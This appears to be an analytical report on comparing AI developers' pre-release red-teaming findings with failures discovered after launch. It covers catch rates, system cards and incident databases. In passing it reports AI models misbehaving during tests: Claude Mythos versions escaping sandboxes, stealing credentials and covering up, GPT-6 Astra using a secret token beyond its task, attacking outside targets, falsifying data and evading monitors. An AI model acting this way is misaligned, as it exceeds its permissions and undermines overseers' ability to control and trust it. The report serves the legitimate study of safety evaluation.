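# Comparing pre-release findings with post-launch discoveries in frontier AI: problems of data and method

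## What a comparison of catches and misses has to count

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, test each model before they release it. They look for ways it could give dangerous help, leak private data or otherwise misbehave, fix some of what they find, and publish an account of the work. After release, users, outside researchers, journalists and the companies' own staff find further failures. It is hard to work out what share of a model's problems the testing caught by comparing the records from before and after release, because different people compile them for different purposes, and the product has often changed in between.

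Much of the testing is called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe red teaming in which experts write the hostile prompts by hand, a program generates them in bulk, or a team combines the two. The term has no agreed boundary. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated red teaming overlaps with benchmarking, in which a developer runs a set of test prompts and scores the answers.

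Developers describe this testing, along with a model's risks and safeguards, in a system card published with the model. OpenAI has published system cards for GPT-4, DALL-E 3 and o1, among others. Kaur writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026) that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model.

The comparison also has to distinguish flaws from incidents. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of a system that allows an undesirable effect, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is a real-world event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Both definitions follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the forms through which people report AI failures. One flaw can lead to many incidents or none. Red teamers mostly find flaws and newspapers mostly cover incidents, so a tally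 that combines the two counts different things together.

### Four histories of a flaw

A catch is a flaw that the developer finds and then fixes or reduces before release. Red teamers testing OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden subject, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system.

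Developers find other flaws before release, but the flaws are still there at launch. A mild case is the wordiness of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic mentioned when it released the model in April 2026.

A miss is a flaw present at launch that the developer had not found and somebody discovered afterwards. Opus 4.7 had one too, which came from the attempt to reduce the wordiness. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its answers short. (A system prompt is the standing text that a product places before every conversation.) According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, so the company shipped the line with the model on April 16. While investigating user complaints, it then ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed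 the line on April 20.

In the last history, nobody ever discovers the flaw. No record includes such flaws, so any count of "all the flaws in the model" leaves them out.

Software engineers have sorted bugs in much the same way for decades. *Post-Release Defect Removal*, a chapter of the textbook *The Economics of Software Quality*, distinguishes defects that testers found but nobody fixed in time, defects nobody knew about at release, and "bad fixes", which are new defects introduced by repairing old ones. Anthropic's length limit closely resembles a bad fix.

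### The catch rate and what it needs

The catch rate is catches divided by catches plus misses, over a stated set of flaws and a stated period. It also comes from software, where it is called defect removal efficiency. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (2011) calculates it by dividing the number of defects found during development by that number plus the defects customers report in the first 90 days after release. If the developers found 90 and the customers 10, the efficiency is 90%. Jones put the US average at about 85%, based on more than 13,000 projects. He also called the measure "tricky" in real life, because of bad fixes, invalid reports, defects inherited from earlier versions and defects that the company's own staff find after release.

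Flaws that were known and shipped are neither clearly catches nor clearly misses. If a model has 60 catches, 10 known and shipped flaws and 30 misses, leaving out the ten, as the definition does, gives a catch rate of 60/90, or 67%. Someone interested in how good the testers were at finding flaws would count the ten as successes and get 70%, while someone interested in what reached the public would count them as failures and get 60%. All three rates are defensible, but a published figure is hard to use unless its author says how these flaws were counted.

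Before calculating a ratio of catches to misses, researchers need to settle on a common list of flaws, a unit of counting, a matching rule, a severity scale, the version tested, and an equal period of observation.

Ahmad and colleagues say that after a red-teaming campaign OpenAI still has to work out which examples fall under its existing policies, and sometimes whether to write a new policy. So the developer may not decide that a behaviour is a flaw until a tester has produced it. If users later complain about a behaviour that the developer never regarded as a flaw, it appears among the post-launch discoveries but not among the pre-release findings.

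The choice of what to count can by itself change the catch rate. OpenAI's red teamers record single prompts with their answers, or whole conversations, but the finding about visual synonyms was a category of prompts. Suppose testers discover five gaps in a model's defences and log ten prompts for each, and the public later discovers five other gaps and reports each once. The catch rate is 50/55, or 91%, if we count prompts and reports, but 5/10, or 50%, if we count gaps.

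The comparison needs a rule for when a pre-release finding and a later failure count as the same thing. One possible rule, from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), is to call a failure new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have dealt with it. Severity matters too. Lecture slides from a software quality course at the Rochester Institute of Technology warn that teams can make many metrics look good by finding more or fewer cosmetic problems, and advise filtering out the minor ones. That only works if pre-release findings and later failures are rated on the same severity scale.

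A comparison also has to record which version of the system each finding came from. Red teamers may work on an early snapshot with no safeguards, one with some safeguards, or one close to the final product, and Ahmad and colleagues caution that findings from early snapshots can be obsolete by the time the system is finished. If testers found a flaw in a raw snapshot and it was gone at launch, routine safety training might have removed it without their involvement, so counting it as a catch could be a mistake. Records made after launch are less detailed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and the location. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free-text fields.

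### Why published records distort the rate

Suppose testers caught 70 flaws in a model and missed 30. The true catch rate is 70%, but an outsider can see only the catches that the developer published and the misses that became public.

A developer whose testing catches 70 problems and misses 30 can have different visible catch rates, depending on how many of each become public. If it publishes 20% of its catches (14) and 50% of the misses become public (15), the visible rate is 14/(14+15), or 48%. If it publishes 50% of its catches (35) and only 10% of the misses become public (3), the visible rate is 35/(35+3), or 92%.

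In general, with C catches, M misses, a share p of catches published and a share q of misses made public,

visible catch rate = pC / (pC + qM).

The visible odds of catch to miss are the true odds multiplied by p/q, which is 0.4 in the first example and 5 in the second. If p and q are equal, the visible rate is right on average, even when both are as low as 5%, though with so few visible cases it will vary by chance.

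The formula is more worrying when used to infer the true catch rate from the visible one. If an outsider counts as many published catches as public misses, the visible rate is 50%, but the true rate is 71% if p/q is 0.4 and 17% if p/q is 5. A visible rate of 50% is therefore compatible with both good and poor testing, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow the range.

Neither p nor q is known. Learning p would require the developer's full internal list of findings, from which it selects what goes into the system card. Learning q would require a list of all misses, including those that users encountered but never reported and those that the company noticed but did not disclose. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) observes that private companies hold most of the information about how these systems perform after deployment. There is also little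 reason to expect p and q to stay constant. A developer that starts writing longer system cards will raise its visible catch rate even if its testing has not improved.

The software precedent mostly doesn't have this problem. A company that computes its own defect removal efficiency takes the first number from its own files, so p is 1. Its customers have a support contract and a reason to complain, so q is probably high. Outsiders who apply the same fraction to AI models have neither advantage.

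### Misses that nobody has found yet

A miss is counted only once someone finds it, so a model's measured catch rate tends to fall with time. Suppose 10 of the 30 misses in the example are found in the first month and the other 20 over the rest of the year. The catch rate is 70/80, or 88%, after one month and 70% after twelve. A comparison of last month's model with last year's will therefore show progress even if there has been none. Jones noticed the same effect in software figures. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group stops counting 30 days after release, so its rates are higher than his, which cover 90 days.

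The remedy is to give every model the same window, but a short window misses problems that surface slowly. Drug safety gives some idea of the delay. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that, of 52 new cancer drugs to which the US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, 36 later drew a safety action such as a new warning. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Drugs differ from AI models, and a regulator acts some time after the first signs of trouble, but few AI models stay in public use for that long. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and its successor in April, so even a 90-day window on the older model runs past the launch of the newer one.

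Two models of the same age may also differ enormously in exposure, meaning the number of uses, users or conversations in which a failure could have occurred. Krishnan criticises the software measure of defect removal efficiency for ignoring such differences in *Enhancing Defect Removal Efficiency Using Adoption Rate for Released Products*, and proposes multiplying it by the product's adoption rate. The criticism is sound, but the correction is crude. Doubling a product's adoption rate doubles its score even if its defects haven't changed, and, as Krishnan concedes, the result is no longer a percentage.

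The number of trials matters most for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, has about a 0.5% chance of finding it, assuming the prompts resemble real use. Ten million conversations will produce it about a hundred times. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, has calculated that when the question is whether a harm occurs once in 1,000 answers or once in 2,000, 520 clean answers shift the odds by a factor of only 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence at all. Common failures are much easier to rule out, since 299 clean answers keep the risk of wrongly clearing a 1% failure rate below 5%. Red teaming that reliably separates safe models from unsafe ones needs far fewer trials than a fixed list of prompts. A miss is therefore weak evidence against the testers if it took millions of users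 to bring out, but much stronger evidence if it turned up in one conversation in fifty.

Software researchers can estimate how many flaws nobody has found with the Lincoln index, which uses the overlap between two independent searches. If one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The teams have found 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain undiscovered. If both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The first team's findings also have to stay unfixed while the second team searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) adds that the index holds for a static codebase but may be of little use where developers change the code quickly.

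Li and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the next use of a system will show a new kind of failure. Their procedure updates an upper bound on this probability after each test, and a developer can stop testing once the bound drops below a chosen level. Unlike ordinary confidence limits, the bound stays valid when it is checked repeatedly. But it doesn't show how many flaws remain. A thousand undiscovered flaws that each appear once in ten million uses would together still fall well below a bound of one in a thousand.

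There may be no total number of flaws to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, finds no reason to believe that the supply of undiscovered security holes in software is limited in practice. If AI models are similar, as seems likely, a catch rate can only describe the flaws that somebody has found.

### A product that changes after launch

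A flaw counts as a miss only if it was present at launch, and flaws found later often were not. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Grok team traced this to a July 7 code update that brought discarded instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If the company's account is right, no test of the model before its release could have found the flaw, because it did not exist yet.

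Less spectacular cases are probably more common. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed poor answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. In spring 2026 answers got worse again, this time in Claude Code. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made the model seem forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Programmers who used the same models through Anthropic's API saw no decline.

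A user who wrote in early April that Opus 4.6 had become forgetful was reporting a real failure. If the report were filed only under the model's name, it would count as a miss against tests that Anthropic ran before February. Treating each update as a separate release, with its own catches and misses, would be fairer, because Anthropic did test these changes. But developers publish system cards for models and seldom for prompt edits, so outsiders would have almost no pre-release findings to count.

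The length limit of April 16 shows how fine the distinction can be. It went out to users of both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. The damage to Opus 4.7 was a miss because that model launched the same day, but the same line of text was a post-launch change for Opus 4.6, which was already about two months old.

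## What system cards report and leave out

Outsiders who want to count the problems a developer found before release have to start with the system card, because testers' logs normally stay inside the company. Before publishing the card, staff sort the findings, fix some of the problems, test again, and check the draft for dangerous or commercially sensitive detail. The findings that drop out at each stage are not a random sample.

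### From a tester's log to a published sentence

Triage usually removes the most findings. Staff merge duplicates, discard failures they cannot reproduce, set aside behaviour that breaks no policy and rank the rest by severity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of a steep reduction, although here a program did the logging. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last turn of each in a simulation. An automated monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour on a scale up to 4. It gave a 1 or a 2 on about 7,400 tasks (13.62%) and a 3 on 34 tasks.

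OpenAI describes four of those 34 cases in the card. In one, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. If a customer later reports something similar, outsiders can compare it with that example, but they have no such description of the other 30 cases.

Fixing a flaw often makes it harder to see in a system card. OpenAI trains its models to withstand attacks from GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming system, and checks that old jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to abandon its refusals) no longer work. The card reports the percentage of a fixed set of these attacks that Astra refused. A jailbreak that worked in spring and fails in September therefore appears only as a fraction of a percentage point in that figure.

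System cards may omit the problems that developers have dealt with most thoroughly, because developers stop running a test once every new model passes it. OpenAI has retired two of its tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read, after recent models scored near the maximum on both. This is a sensible use of testing time, but if the weakness came back in a later model, that model's card would have no figure for it.

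Because system cards describe the model that customers get, they tend to be more specific about known flaws that shipped than about flaws caught and fixed before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. OpenAI warns that misbehaviour is harder to monitor in Astra than in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information. These admissions are useful, but they don't count towards a catch rate.

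The system card for Claude Mythos Preview is one exception. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic described how earlier versions of the model had escaped from their sandboxes, collected passwords and other credentials, and covered up what they had done. The final version did these things much less. An outsider can record this as one problem caught before release or as several, depending on the unit of counting.

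Review before publication is the hardest stage for outsiders to examine. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release and drafted a summary for the system card (METR, 2026). Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR discloses this arrangement, and there is no sign that Anthropic removed anything unwelcome, but readers can see only the final text.

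Developers sometimes name a test but withhold the result. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google had done this repeatedly in its brief account of Gemini 3 Pro, and that Anthropic had done it several times in a 150-page card. Anthropic at least acknowledges the practice in its *Risk Report* (2026), a longer document on catastrophic risks that has a section on the scope of redaction.

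A comparison suffers more if readers don't know that the test took place. Suppose users discover a flaw in October that the developer had found in August, before release, and left out of the card. Outsiders will record that pre-release testing missed the flaw, and the error will stand unless the developer later discloses what it knew. A list of every test the developer ran, even without results, would at least show which areas could contain such errors.

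A system card can also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026 and had listed six changes to it by September 29. It corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding a misconfiguration, removed a chart of how often the model reasons about its own grading, and added an appendix with Astra's results on revised versions of some alignment tests. Two researchers who cite "the Astra card" may therefore be using different numbers.

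Scores for older models can also change between system cards. OpenAI cautions that the figures it gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol's own card is therefore a better source for its failure rate at release than a later model's card.

### Tested versions and released versions

Outside testers often get access to a model late and for only a short time. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. METR had access to Opus 5.5 over 10 business days. Neither period leaves much time to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

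An early version of a model can also differ from the final one in important ways. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the more capable version errs on the safe side when estimating dangerous capability, but it complicates a count of failures caught before release. Tests of an early version can't find failures that arose in the last weeks of training.

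Developers sometimes test many versions of a model before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. Readers can interpret a failure rate from these tests only if the developer says which snapshot it came from. A description like "near-final" does not establish whether a flaw was still present at launch.

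### What a rate after mitigation hides

Suppose one attack succeeds in 40% of attempts before a fix and 2% after it, while another goes from 3% to 2%. A developer that reports only on the finished model will publish 2% for both, even though the first fix prevents 38 successes in every 100 attempts and the second prevents one.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish test results from before and after safety measures are added. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safety measures and refuses no request. A post-mitigation model has had safety training, or has filters on its inputs and outputs, and is usually the version available to the public. Testing the pre-mitigation model gives a rough idea of what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or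 stealing the model. Post-mitigation tests show whether the safeguards work, but only against the attacks the testers thought of.

Refusal test results can mislead when a system card doesn't also report what the model knows. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks safe, but if it has dangerous knowledge, its developer should not let the public download it, because people can remove the safety training. Refusal tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that agrees to everything may know nothing that would help someone make a weapon.

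Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge using chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered only 55% and 45% of the mild questions correctly. Refusal rates alone would not show that o1 knew more than Claude and Gemini, and knowledge scores alone would not show that GPT-4o complied more often than o1.

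Publishing both rates would be a large improvement, but it would still not show the size of a catch. Bowen and colleagues note that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so an unprotected version may never have existed. In that case, the developer has to build one.

Suppose a helpful-only model complies with 60% of some class of requests, and ordinary safety training brings this down to 10%. Red teamers then find a gap in the training, and a patch cuts the rate to 2%. The comparison that Bowen and colleagues propose would show a fall of 58 percentage points, but only 8 of those came from the red teamers' finding. To measure the effect of that finding, outsiders need the rate just before and just after the patch, on the same test.

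### Which developers reported both rates

Bowen and colleagues reviewed the leading developers' reports as of early 2025 and found OpenAI's the best. Its system card for o1 compared the model with and without mitigations on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and included scores and descriptions of the methods. OpenAI was slower to report on Deep Research, a product built on its o3 model. It initially gave only a "medium" risk rating and promised to publish a system card later.

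For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions and reported whether they had crossed set thresholds, but it published no results on the same dangers for the models with safeguards. It also didn't define "low-refusal", so readers could not tell how often refusals still masked these versions' capabilities.

Google reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5. It said that refusals had increased but gave no rates. Bowen and colleagues found this especially worrying because Google let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on data they chose, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

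The remaining developers in the review publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and alter them. This makes the unprotected rate more important than the protected one, but these developers said the least about it. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors. Readers could not tell which version it had tested. In its cybersecurity tests, Meta described some models as "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. Alibaba gave basic results for its protected Qwen models, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for V3 or R1.

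Independent testers did not fill the gap. METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute worked mostly with models that had mitigations in place, probably because developers gave them nothing else. Regulation might have helped. Bowen and colleagues found that the second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for AI would have explicitly required developers to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, contained no such requirement.

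The cards of September 2026 are much more detailed than most of these, but a good deal of the testing falls between the two definitions. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks and its jailbreak tests on Astra after safety training but without the filters and other safeguards around the product, so the tested model had more protection than an unprotected model but less than the one customers use. OpenAI says that classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, make jailbreaking much harder in practice, but it doesn't measure how much harder in its jailbreak section.

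Test conditions also vary between sections of the same card. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour towards users under 18 with age-specific protections in place, and the security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection on a version with safeguards enabled. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, and used a helpful-only variant to see how well it could run a covert influence campaign. Each choice suits the question being asked, but the differences make the results unsuitable for averaging or direct comparison.

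The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a direct comparison, with and without extra safeguards, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. Without them, prompt injection against the model as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time. With two safeguards on, one scanning incoming text and the other blocking dangerous actions, it succeeded in none of 129 scenarios.

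This is close to what a comparison needs, since it identifies the safeguards and gives a rate on each side. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero in 129 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Since 3.7% of 129 isn't a whole number, Anthropic presumably made several attempts at each scenario, but the article doesn't give the number of attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations, with more safeguards on Fable. Anthropic could quite easily go further and run the same attacks on both, which would show what the additional safeguards achieve.

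### Two findings from September 2026

The table gives one finding from each of the month's two main cards, with the details a later comparison would need. The Astra finding comes from tests in simulated workplace software. OpenAI designed the tasks to invite mistakes but left a safe way to complete each one. The Opus 5.5 finding comes from the executive summary of Anthropic's card.

| Detail | GPT-6 Astra: unwanted outcomes in office tasks | Claude Opus 5.5: malicious requests to an agent |
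|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Astra with and without a "confirmation policy"; no snapshot date | Opus 5.5 without the additional production safeguards |
| Number of trials | Not stated with the results | Not stated with the finding |
| Rate before the fix | 3.4% | In words: it refused malicious requests least often of the models tested |
| Rate after the fix | 3.0% | Not stated with the finding |
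| Fix | Instructions on when to ask for the user's approval | Production safeguards, described in general terms |
| Remaining risk | Unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases, data leaks in 4.5% | No figure stated with the finding |

The Astra entry looks nearly complete, but it omits the number of trials. If OpenAI ran 1,000 separate tasks under each condition, the difference between 3.4% and 3.0% could easily be chance. Ruling that out at the usual 95% level would take about 15,000 tasks per condition, or perhaps fewer if both conditions used the same tasks. Two of the component rates rose, with data leaks going from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruption from zero to 0.3%. OpenAI writes that the policy further reduced unwanted outcomes, but the reported figures don't show whether it did so for Astra.

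The same instructions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, a much more convincing reduction. Astra had less room to improve because OpenAI had already trained it to take care over consequential actions. That training is probably the more important fix, but the results table doesn't include Astra's rate before it. Sol's 18.8% is not a reliable substitute, because Sol may differ from Astra in many other respects.

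OpenAI measured unauthorised transactions before it released Astra and found a rate of 4.3% on hard cases. The rate doesn't show whether those transactions were duplicate orders, purchases over budget or payments to fraudsters. If a newspaper reported in December that Astra had bought things its users didn't ask for, this would not be a miss, because OpenAI had already measured that behaviour. But if the newspaper's case involved a fraudster and OpenAI's tests involved only duplicate orders, some researchers would call it a miss.

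The Opus 5.5 entry is candid but almost unusable, because "lowest" could mean that it refused 90% where other models refused 92%, or 50% where they refused 90%. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* relays a more precise result, that in about 2,000 scenarios Opus 5.5 tried to get around its instructions 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. This is also hard to interpret without the older models' rate. An 85% reduction could be a fall from 20% of scenarios to 3%, which is about 60 scenarios, or from 1% to 0.15%, which is about three. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the company had widened its alignment tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, so part of any difference from an earlier model's published score may come from the new tests.

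The fullest entry in the Astra card comes from UK AISI, the UK government's AI institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The entry gives the number of runs, both rates and the difference in instructions. Apollo was similarly exact, reporting that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100.

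Both organisations also described limits on what their figures show. Apollo found that Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI could not yet tell how far Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated had affected its attacks. These limits matter when comparing the rates with behaviour after launch, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

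### Which missing details would help an attacker

Developers have good reasons to withhold some things. Readers could misuse a working jailbreak or a correct answer to a question about nerve agents. Test questions lose their value if they end up in the next model's training data. Details of training methods help competitors. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify some secrecy and suggest that developers give the full methods and results to government institutes when they can't publish them.

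Most of the details missing from the table would not help an attacker. They include the number of office tasks OpenAI ran, the date of the model snapshot it used, and the dates on which testers found a flaw and engineers fixed it. OpenAI published UK AISI's run counts for attacks on software suppliers, even though such attacks are a far more sensitive subject than unwanted purchases.

The case for publishing failure rates is less clear-cut. Attackers can use a high remaining rate to choose which type of attack to try, and a thief can infer from a high rate before mitigation that the unprotected model is worth stealing. But Anthropic has already announced that Opus 5.5 refuses malicious requests less often than other models when its extra safeguards are off, and OpenAI has announced that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors. Attackers learn where to look from these statements, and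 the exact percentages add little. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could report only whether the model crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude 3, or publish the rate after fixing the weakness.

The most useful figures missing from system cards may be simple counts of flaws, which a developer could publish without helping anyone build a weapon. For example, a developer could state that its testers logged 400 distinct flaws, that it fixed 310 before launch and launched with the other 90 unfixed, and that the card describes 25 of the 310. Outsiders could then calculate that the developer published 8% of the flaws it fixed before launch.

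Publishing flaw counts might embarrass the developer. A company that logs 400 flaws looks worse than one that logs 40, even if the only difference is that it searched ten times as hard, so no company has much reason to publish first. Confidential reporting to a government institute would remove some of that pressure, provided that all developers used the same definition of a distinct flaw.

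## How failures reach public incident databases

A developer's published findings cover only one side of the comparison, so outsiders usually look for post-launch failures in public databases of AI incidents. Researchers often cite the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). All three depend mainly on news stories, so they contain the failures that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and thought worth publishing.

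### What the three databases count

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and its editors decide what becomes an entry. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they don't rule on whether the allegation is true.

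By default the editors leave out errors that never got beyond testing or a private draft, demonstrations of attacks that nobody has used, and ordinary outages or drops in quality. Anthropic's length limit for Opus 4.7 was a clear miss, but it only made a programming tool slightly worse, so it would probably not qualify. Invented legal citations count as an incident if a lawyer files them in court, but normally not if the lawyer spots them in the draft, although the model has the same flaw in both cases.

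The OECD builds AIM automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Language models made by OpenAI then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. Another model uses three of the articles to write the title, summary and labels, including one for severity. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

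The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as separate events. The cause of a failure often comes out after those four days, which makes it harder to establish whether the failure was a miss. Anthropic, for example, took more than a week to find the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. AIID editors attach later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings to the original entry, so an AIID record can improve with time.

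AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public and reviews them before publication, but it covers controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, list some of its entries from 2024, including a period when ChatGPT produced gibberish and a report that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' images. Testers might have caught the gibberish before release, but the Adobe complaint was about the source of the training images, which no test of the model's behaviour would have revealed.

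*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives recent sizes for the AIID and AIM. The AIAAIC figures in the table are older and come from Agarwal and Nene.

| | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Harm (incidents) and events that could plausibly lead to it (hazards) | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
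| Origin of the records | Public submissions, mostly news articles, reviewed by editors | News articles, sorted by language models | Public submissions and media coverage, reviewed before publication |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) | 905 entries (May 2024) |
| Name of the system | Yes, when the source gives it | Not among the fields the OECD lists | Yes |
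| Model version | No separate field | Not among the fields the OECD lists | No separate field in 2024 |

An entry may therefore name ChatGPT but not the model behind it, and some entries don't name a product at all. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from how an output looks or from market share. This rule keeps the records accurate but leaves gaps that outsiders can't fill.

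Many entries also have little to do with the failures testers look for. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and found that most arose from how people used the systems, and that malicious use was common. When a scammer clones somebody's voice, the cloning tool may be working as its developer intended. Whether this is a miss depends on whether the developer had set out to prevent such use, which the entry is unlikely to show.

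### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a database:

1. Detection: the harm happens and somebody is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
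5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Suppose an American student asks a chatbot for help with an essay and gets a stream of abuse. The student notices immediately, can see the chatbot's name at the top of the page, and quickly takes a screenshot and posts it. The post spreads, reporters write about it and the company apologises. By then, a volunteer for the AI Incident Database (AIID) or a news crawler would probably find it.

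Scope is the only filter likely to keep out a story that has gone this far. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that an offensive answer isn't automatically an incident, and tell them to look for something more, such as psychological injury or a person who relied on the answer. They also advise against using untraceable screenshots, but by this point a story usually has better sources, and often somebody who says they were hurt. The AIID does include offensive chatbots. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, discuss its entry on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and sexist messages within a day of its launch.

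At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one refusal, so cannot notice a pattern. Any who are suspicious may blame the bank rather than its software. The lender has the data but no reason to publish it, and no applicant can afford to sue. If a local journalist wrote about it, the AIID's mostly English-speaking contributors might never see the article. The case also falls outside AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a "sudden" event, and Li, Bickersteth and colleagues note that gradual harms are unlikely to appear in either database. Eventually the lender replaces the system without anyone having named the problem. A chatbot whose medical advice was slightly worse in Bengali than in English would face most of the same obstacles.

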